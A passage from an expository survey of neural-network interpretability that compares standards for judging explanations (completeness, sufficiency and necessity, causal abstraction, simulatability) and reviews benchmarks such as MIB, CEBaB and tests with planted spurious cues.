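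So the layers did contain activity that carried the ideas, but the labels did not identify it. Single neurons may have been an unfavourable test, since Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing just one neuron changed the answer. The result also applies less directly to attribution graphs, which include a unit only if it has a substantial attribution to the output. A supernode's label can still be wrong, because attribution shows that the units matter but not what they represent.

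A label can also score well without describing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read texts with certain tokens marked and judged from each description whether the feature was active on the marked tokens.

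The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart for the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token. The scores fell to about chance, so the test does not produce high scores in every case.

The likely explanation is that a network with random weights still passes on which token it has read. In an untrained copy, one feature was active on "trainers" whether the text was about people, simulators or running shoes. A feature like that is easy to describe even though the network hasn't processed the word's meaning.

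Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, and one of their measurements suggests that they do. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description fit. A high description score is therefore better evidence of a learned idea when the feature responds to many different words for that idea. For example, it is stronger evidence for a "Texas" feature that is active on "Houston", "Austin" and "Texan" than for one that is active only on "Texas".

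## What makes a high-level account correct

An account can be wrong about the network even if every label in it describes its units well. Whether it is wrong depends on what we require of it, and researchers have used at least four standards. The first is that the scores add up to the output. The second is that the named parts are both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. The third is that the account responds to interventions as the network does. The fourth is that people who have the account can predict the network better than people who don't.

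### Scores that add up

Some attribution methods divide an output among units so that nothing is left over. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this requirement completeness and define it for a model f, an input x and a baseline, which can be one example or a whole distribution of examples:

sum of all attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

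(The completeness score of an attribution graph is something else.)

Completeness is appealing because it fixes the total attribution. If the Labrador score is 8 for a photograph and 2 for the baseline, the attributions must add up to 6. A method can't make every unit look important, and an attribution of 3 means half of the difference. People who favour completeness usually also want linearity, which requires that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients satisfies both requirements, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues note that users commonly consider such methods more reliable than simple gradients, and list applications in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis.

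### Parts that are enough and parts that are needed

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections. It is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce the behaviour alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measures sufficiency by the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit gives a different output from the full network. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears when we remove the circuit and keep everything else. Arora and colleagues ran both tests on their 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement.

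This standard needs no rule for dividing credit, because the evidence is what the network does after an intervention. It does need to test both sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency alone can't show that any particular part matters, because the complete network is always sufficient for its own behaviour. The first layer is necessary for nearly everything the network does, so a part can be necessary without having much to do with this behaviour in particular. A circuit that passes both tests may still be mislabelled, since neither test uses the labels.

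### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests the labels too, by requiring each named part to behave as its name implies. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. Suppose we think that it adds the first two and then adds the third. Testing this takes three ingredients:

- **The high-level model** is a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one. Here S₁ = x + y, w = z, and the output is S₁ + w.
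- **The alignment** assigns each variable to a place in the network. We might guess that the activity at location L₁ holds S₁ and the activity at L₂ holds w.
- **An interchange intervention** runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copies the activity at one location from the source run into the base run.

Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6. The network normally outputs 6 for the base. In the high-level model, the source's value of S₁ is 4 + 5 = 9, and putting this into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. So if L₁ holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network must output 12 when we copy the source's activity at L₁ into the base run. If L₁ held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

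One correct answer doesn't show that L₁ holds x + y, because the swap would also give 12 if L₁ held y + z (1 + 5 + 6). The source 4, 5, 7 separates the two hypotheses, since the swap would give 12 if L₁ held x + y but 13 if it held y + z. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the high-level model to agree for every pair of inputs, both when L₁ is swapped and when L₂ is. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share of outputs that match the high-level model's, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

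The procedure is activation patching, except that we predict the output's new value instead of only measuring whether the output changes. Geiger and colleagues argue that this tells us more than attribution can. In the base run above, L₁ and L₂ each contribute 3 to the output of 6, so attribution would give them equal scores, even though one holds a sum and the other holds a copy of z.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with several words like "every" and "no". A classifier based on the language model BERT got 88% right on the hardest version of the task, and an older kind of network got 46%. The swaps showed that the BERT classifier partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm for the task, but revealed no such structure in the older network.

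Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make a more general case for the standard in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They use it to answer the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to implement an algorithm. They argue that the two must match both in what does happen and in what would happen under interventions. On this view, a high-level account is correct if it correctly predicts what would happen if its own parts were changed.

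### An observer who predicts better

Simulatability is how well somebody can predict a model's outputs, and an explanation is good by this standard if it improves those predictions. This standard involves the person reading the account, while the other three only compare the account with the network. CRAFT's tests on huskies, leaves and foxes used this idea with human participants. Such studies are expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the participants with language models.

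Their observer has to predict a text classifier's answers, in three phases:

1. The observer reads a description of the task. In some versions it also gets a global explanation, which lists the concepts that matter for each class and words that illustrate them.
2. It studies example texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each text. Some versions skip this phase.
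3. It predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. It gets no explanations of these texts, because they could give the answer away.

The score is the share of the observer's predictions that match the classifier's outputs, including its mistakes, so an observer who only does the task well will get some predictions wrong. Poché and colleagues used four datasets: short biographies to sort by occupation, two sets of film reviews, and tweets to sort by emotion. They ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and other settings with GPT-4o-mini as the observer, for about $7. Accuracies from different settings aren't comparable, so they ranked the methods within each setting and combined the rankings as votes.

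Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind CRAFT, came first. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent patterns. Using the classifier's raw neurons as the concepts came fourth, and giving no explanation came fifth. Principal component analysis and a closely related technique, singular value decomposition, came last, so their explanations were worse than none. Non-negative matrix factorisation also came first with two versions of Gemini 1.5, in a smaller set of experiments. Listing the five words that most activate a concept worked better than giving it a label chosen with the help of a stronger language model.

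We can learn little from these rankings about how much the explanations help. When the observer saw the real class names, Poché and colleagues found no significant difference between prompts with and without explanations. GPT-4o-mini could presumably recognise a surgeon's biography without them. Explanations clearly helped only after the researchers replaced the class names with codes, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". Even then, some of the gain may come from learning what the codes stand for rather than how the classifier decides. Adding explanations of single texts to the global explanation didn't help further. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that people would rank the methods in the same order.

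The argument for this standard is that an explanation fails if nobody can use it. The concepts found by singular value decomposition did well on several measures of how much information they preserve, but they were of little use for prediction. However, an observer can also make good predictions from a false account of the network's internals. A rule such as "reviews containing 'dull' get a negative label" may predict a classifier very well even if the classifier reacts to something else that usually accompanies that word. And a correct account with 100,000 edges would probably be too large for anyone to use.

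### Two functions on which the standards disagree

The standards can lead to different conclusions even when we know the function completely. Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of two activations, and both are 1. Either activation is sufficient to keep the output at 1 when the other is set to zero, so neither is necessary. Ablating one at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, even though ablating both would reduce the output to 0.

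Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by averaging over every order in which we could add the units. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount the output rises when we add that unit. Whichever of a and b we add first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each unit therefore has a Shapley value of ½, and the scores add up to the output.

Now let the output be a × b, again with both units at 1. Removing either unit reduces the output to 0. The gradient with respect to a is b, which is 1, so activation times gradient gives a a score of 1, and b gets the same score by symmetry. The scores sum to 2, twice the output, so they are wrong as a way of dividing the output between the units, but each correctly predicts the effect of ablating its unit alone.

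| Measure | max(a, b) | a × b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output when a = b = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall when we remove only a | 0 | 1 |
| Fall when we remove both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ |
| Activation × gradient for each unit | undefined at a tie | 1 |

For activations of 0 and 1, the first function is a logical OR and the second is a logical AND. A classifier that looks for "floppy ear or long snout" can do without one of them, while one that looks for "floppy ear and long snout" needs both. The Shapley values are the same for both functions, so someone who sees only those scores can't predict how the classifier's output will change when the ear disappears.

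An interchange intervention does distinguish OR from AND. With the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 0), swapping in the source's value of a leaves OR at 1 but changes AND to 0. A high-level model that computes OR will therefore fail this test on a network that computes AND. However, someone has to propose OR or AND before running the test, while attribution can be run without any hypothesis.

I would not call either set of scores a mistake.

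They are answers to different questions, one about how to divide up the output and the other about what a single removal would do, and readers go wrong when they mistake one for the other.

### What additive scores can't tell us

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of misreading can be as bad as guessing. Take a model with a single feature, an input of x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), whatever the method. Compare two models:

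- The first is f(x) = x. It rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls along the line 3 − 2x and reaches 1 at x = 1.

Both get an attribution of 1, but a slightly larger x would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the output. Likewise, a score of zero doesn't imply that the output ignores the feature. The same problem arises in models with many features, because linearity gives each feature in a sum of separate functions the same attribution it would get in a one-feature model.

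The theorem applies when someone uses only the attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near x, such as rising and falling. For any complete and linear method, their worst-case probability of being right among rising models and their worst-case probability among falling models add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around x and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and the usual methods give the right answer for them.

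A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than chance on images. The image tests may have been unfavourable because they scored single pixels, and one pixel rarely matters much.

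Additive scores remain correct statements about the difference between an input and a baseline, but the result rules out some conclusions that people draw from them. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. They propose instead changing the feature many times and observing the output. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a meaningful sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

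The argument doesn't depend on the features being pixels. We can treat the amounts of each concept in a hidden layer as the inputs and apply the argument to the layers above, as long as those layers are rich enough. If the concepts come from the penultimate layer, the only layer above isn't rich enough, because it computes each class score as a weighted sum of its inputs.

### Many accounts that pass the same tests

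Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one account of a network can pass the intervention tests used for circuits and for causal abstraction. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check for "a but not b" and for "b but not a" and combine the results. These two accounts are incompatible as descriptions of the same network because their intermediate steps differ.

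Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with their activity, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions would always succeed. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each algorithm.

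Larger networks allowed more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

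These counts come from particular networks and don't prove a general theorem. XOR is also a very easy test to pass because, apart from some added noise, it has only four different inputs that could expose a wrong account. The drop with more tasks fits this explanation. The circuit search also tested only sufficiency. Requiring necessity would presumably exclude some of the 85 circuits, just as it excludes "a alone" as an account of max(a, b). In response to doubts about scale, Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

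They also discuss whether it matters that more than one account fits. If an account lets us predict and control the network, we may not care that another account does too. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and predict the same results. This is a good reply for an engineer who wants to adjust an output, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a model worked out "Austin" through Texas or had memorised it, because that question is about the intermediate step. Choosing the simplest account doesn't settle it either, since in these experiments several accounts still remained.

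### Alignments that fit anything

An idea may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often transform a layer's activity before they swap part of it. This transformation, called an alignment map, must be reversible so that the result can go back into the network. Distributed alignment search trains the map until the swaps have the effects that the high-level model predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of such a change of description. One circuit takes four inputs, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and then compares the answers. Another checks whether the first two match but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. This second circuit has no part that checks the last pair, but we can recover whether they match by comparing its first result with its final answer. If this new variable replaces the old one, the second circuit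 becomes the first. Geiger and his colleagues warn that loose rules for such mappings may lead to too many claims about what a system represents.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, given these assumptions:

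- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The reason is roughly that every input produces its own pattern of activity. A sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the input from that pattern, look up the value the algorithm's variable should have, and set the network to a pattern of activity that produces the required answer. The swaps then succeed because of information stored in the map.

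The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that anybody could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. Their task was to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, and their algorithm had one variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that had never learned the task. In these cases the alignment map must be doing much of the computation.

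Testing whether a map generalises can help show whether it has found a variable the model uses. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, it mostly failed. A map that had found the model's own variable for name order should have worked for any names. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which mappings to allow. The test must be demanding, though, because the flexible maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

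### Restricting the alignment

The more common reply is to allow only simple maps, usually rotations of the activity, on the assumption that networks store ideas as directions. The proof then no longer applies. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear map succeeded only as the model learned the task, as we would hope. But they could offer no principled reason to stop at linear maps, and there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways.

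Simple maps aren't safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. Here is a small version of their main example. Suppose a layer holds two numbers:

- g is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. Later layers ignore it.
- n controls the verb. The model writes "are" if n is above zero and "is" if it is below.

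"The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so n = −1 for both. We can describe the same activity with u = g and v = n − g, a reversible linear map. For "the man", u = −1 and v = 0. If we copy u = +1 from "the woman" and keep v at 0, g becomes 1 and n becomes v + g = 1, so the model writes "are". The model then seems to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the layers that choose the verb don't use g. With a rotation instead of this map, copying can raise n to 0 at most, but it would also change the verb if the two values of g were further apart.

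Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a feature of this kind in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. That example is harmless because no one would believe that English verbs depend on gender in this way. Their second case is more worrying because a researcher might well suspect that a language model adds two-digit numbers as people do, by carrying a one when the last digits sum to 10 or more. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well.

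The researchers then removed the two dimensions the map had found. Llama's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The feature was therefore sufficient to control the answer but hardly necessary for producing it. Models can sometimes make up for a missing part, so the ablation isn't conclusive, but a second check supported the same conclusion. In a real case of subject-verb agreement, the activity for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. In the addition case, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer.

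This also applies to attribution graphs, though less directly. Transcoders learn their features from activity in general rather than from a search for one hypothesis, so nobody has optimised the features to make a particular swap succeed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders could still merge a separating direction and a steering direction into one feature, but haven't tested this.

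### Near-linear steps between adjacent layers

Olah and colleagues' argument about adjacent layers answers some of these objections. If a unit computes 2a + 3b and both activations are 1, then ablation, activation times gradient and Shapley values all assign 2 to a and 3 to b. These scores add up to the unit's value, and each equals the amount the unit drops when that input is removed. Attribution graphs rely on this linearity, which holds before each feature's threshold is applied.

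The threshold reintroduces interactions between inputs. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is a logical AND for activations of 0 and 1. When both inputs are 1, each contributes 1 and the constant contributes −1, so the total is 1. From these scores, we would correctly predict that removing either input lowers the unit to 0. But we would also predict that removing both lowers it by 2, which is impossible because the unit can't go below 0. A path through many layers contains many such thresholds, so exact scores for each step don't guarantee a correct prediction for the whole path.

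Linearity also doesn't determine which quantities to treat as the units. For example, 2a + 3b equals 2.5(a + b) − 0.5(a − b). When a and b are both 1, the first expression gives contributions of 2 from a and 3 from b, while the second gives 5 from the sum and 0 from the difference. Both expressions are exact, so choosing between them requires evidence about which of these quantities the network computes and uses.

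## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody has an independent record of which quantities a network trained on ordinary data computes, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Researchers can get around this by establishing part of the answer themselves. They can plant a cue in the training data, build a network that carries out a known algorithm, or change one idea in an input and observe what the network does. They then check whether an attribution method recovers what they already know. Schrouff and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars was a small test of this kind.

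### Captions written into photographs

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV, their method of scoring concept vectors, on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom. In one dataset, the caption always named the object. In others, each photograph had a fixed chance, such as 30%, of getting a random word instead. This chance was the noise level, and they trained four networks, each at a different level.

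Such a network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions. They concluded that a network had used the object if its accuracy stayed high, and that it had depended on the caption if its accuracy fell. They then trained one concept vector on photographs of the class and another on captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, and compared the TCAV scores with the accuracies.

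The TCAV scores agreed well with the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, the networks did well without captions at every noise level, and the object's TCAV score was higher than the caption's. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the object's TCAV score.

Kim and colleagues fairly call this accuracy an approximate ground truth. It shows that the object is sufficient for a correct answer, but the network might also answer correctly from the caption alone, like the network that outputs max(a, b). A test on captions without objects would have helped rule this out.

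They also asked 50 people to use saliency maps to judge the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each person saw four photographs at a time, with maps made by either integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. People correctly judged which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not.

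This is a poor result for saliency maps, since participants knew both candidate ideas and only had to choose between them. It doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV, because nobody in the experiment saw TCAV scores.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

A developer often doesn't know which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

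They confirmed that each network relied on the cue by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class. They also trained networks meant not to rely on the cue, and for these the figure was below 10% for every cue and class. This test gives better evidence than measuring accuracy without the cue, because it shows directly that the cue changes the network's answer.

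An ideal saliency map for a cue-reliant network would highlight only the cue. Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with this ideal using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
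| Reliant network, tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant against sound network, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, came closest to the ideal map. But maps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it (second row). For the dog photographs, the sound network's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal than the reliant network's (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. For the blurred background, no method worked reliably.

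The third row concerns a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't alert such a user to the tag. By their own scale, most of the maps for the two networks were only weakly similar, but a user rarely has a sound copy of the network for comparison, and a difference between maps doesn't reveal that a tag caused it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some of them may be effective.

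TCAV did better than the maps in one respect. When Adebayo and colleagues tested a concept vector for the tag or the stripes, the scores distinguished networks that relied on the cue from sound ones, with no false alarms. The scores did not detect the blur, even with a concept vector for it. When they tested only medical concepts a doctor might propose, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of network for any of the cues. TCAV can confirm that a network relies on a cue only if someone already suspects that cue and tests for it.

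Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings. "Influence" is a method that ranks training images by their effect on a prediction.

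| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Reliant, no warning | Reliant, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the reliant classifier. Without a warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which is not low enough to keep a faulty classifier out of use.

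Planted cues are probably easier to find than natural ideas. A hospital tag looks much the same in every image and marks one class almost perfectly, while a floppy ear varies in shape and usually appears with fur and a snout, so a method that finds the tag may still miss the ear. However, the test on untagged images is harder than ordinary practice in one way, because a developer whose training data contain hospital tags will probably come across some tagged images while inspecting explanations.

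### Networks with a known mechanism

With a planted cue, researchers know which part of the input matters but not how the network processes it. To test an account of the internal steps, they need a network whose steps they already know. They can set the weights by hand, as Lange and colleagues did to expose the shortcut in cross-layer transcoders. They can also train a network to follow a chosen algorithm. They assign each step of the algorithm to a part of the network, then train the network to answer ordinary inputs correctly and to respond as the algorithm would to interchange interventions on those parts.

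*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes one such network. It completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. An algorithm for this might find the name that occurs twice and choose the other. Because Mueller and colleagues know which connections (edges) belong to the network's circuit, they can check how highly a method ranks them. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

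The rest of the benchmark uses ordinary language models, namely GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Nobody knows their true circuits, so Mueller and colleagues score methods by intervention instead. Besides the task with names, the models add and subtract numbers of up to two digits, and answer multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and school science questions. Researchers can submit their own methods to a public leaderboard, which scores them on a hidden test set.

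### Ranking methods for finding circuits

The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, researchers submit scores for the model's edges or components. The organisers use the highest-scoring ones to build circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of all edges upwards. They then replace the activity outside each circuit with activity from a different input and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, using the same fraction that Arora and colleagues used for their neurons.

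Mueller and colleagues plot this fraction against circuit size and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and is higher for methods that find components supporting the right answer. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1. A lower distance is better because it means the circuits behave more like the full model. The circuit performance ratio can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components opposing the right answer may support that answer more strongly than the full model does.

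The next table shows each method's AUROC for the known circuit and its circuit-model distance for the task with names in three ordinary models. Most of the methods are versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Gemma-2 (lower is better) |
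| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Activation patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching of edges, using another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Attribution patching of edges, using average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs, using another input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
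| The same with integrated gradients over activations, using another input | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, using another input | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Attribution to edges does well on these tests, especially with integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues rank integrated gradients over inputs first across all tasks and both summary metrics. Scoring whole components instead of edges does much worse, probably because including a component also includes all its outgoing edges.

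Activation patching measures each edge's effect exactly, so its score of 0.28 on the known circuit is surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. They also point out that patching changes one edge at a time, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together, as with the inputs to the function max(a, b).

The two kinds of score also rank some methods differently. Information flow routes, a method that compares what one component writes with what the next one reads, scored 0.71 on the known circuit but was no better than random scores in Gemma-2. Attribution patching with average activity scored higher than the version using another input on the known circuit, but lower in all three ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues expected the lower scores because the evaluation replaces activity with that from another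 input. A method can therefore do well in ordinary models partly because it uses the same kind of intervention as the evaluation. The benchmark has only one known circuit, so it's hard to tell how much this affects the rankings.

The summary numbers also give little weight to small circuits, which are the only ones a person could hope to read. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the range of sizes, so a method can get an excellent distance even if its smallest circuits are poor.

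### Finding a named variable

In the causal variable localization track, researchers start with an algorithm and submit a place in the model that is supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables. The score is the percentage of interchange interventions on that place that have the predicted effect. The track also includes a task about cities, in which an intervention should change, for instance, the continent the model names for Paris but not the country or language.

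Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to make the interventions succeed, performed best. For a city's continent in Gemma-2, it succeeded 75% of the time on average across layers, compared with 66% for the best selection of plain neurons, 64% for sparse-autoencoder features, and 48% for swapping the whole layer's activity. In the other tasks, sparse-autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons.

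Mueller and colleagues don't find it surprising that distributed alignment search came first, because it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the algorithm. The result for sparse autoencoders matters more for attribution graphs, which use similar features. It suggests that such features don't automatically match the variables a researcher has in mind. But the autoencoders came from public collections and weren't trained for these tasks. A graph can also group several features into one idea, and this test doesn't measure whether those groups are useful.

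The hardest variable to find was the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Even in the best layer, interventions succeeded 65% of the time in Llama and 44% in Gemma. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or the models may add in some other way. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and the benchmark can't show which is correct because nobody knows the right answer in this case.

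### Results from the 2025 competition

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from several attribution methods with those from a slower method that learns which edges it can remove. On the task with names, this gave a circuit performance ratio of 2.43 in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team recomputed the scores on many random samples of the data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign.

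The circuit-model distance was already low, which left little room for improvement. In GPT-2, the best entries reduced it from 0.03 to 0.02. Some results were also uneven. A method that traces whole paths instead of single edges scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, and the method that discards unstable edges scored 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner. Many cells in their results are empty because teams ran their methods on only some of the models.

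Only one team entered the other track, with two methods that add nonlinear steps to the training of distributed alignment search. The average success rate for a city's country in Llama rose from 58% to 70%. The simpler method gave no improvement for the carried 1.

Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible method may find variables the model doesn't use. Arad and colleagues warn of this and call for further checks before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about the model.

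### Changing one idea in a review

In the third approach, researchers change an idea in the input and record how the output changes. This measures the idea's effect without requiring any knowledge of the network's internals. The causal concept effect is the average change in a model's output when we change one idea and hold the others fixed. For a single input, the effect is

individual effect = f(edited input) − f(original input)

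where f is the model's output.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a benchmark for such effects, from 2,299 restaurant reviews. They paid people to rewrite each review as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five people gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars.

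They illustrate the procedure with the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which gets four stars. One edited version, in which the lobster is terrible, gets two stars. If a classifier predicts these same ratings, the effect of changing the food from positive to negative is 2 − 4 = −2.

To estimate this effect by attribution, we need a direction for food in one of the classifier's hidden layers. Suppose the activity along this direction is 1.5 for the original review and averages −0.5 for reviews that criticise the food. If the predicted rating rises by 0.8 stars per unit along the direction, the estimate is

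(−0.5 − 1.5) × 0.8 = −1.6

which misses the observed effect by 0.4 stars. The gradient may have changed along the way, or the direction may not capture everything about the food.

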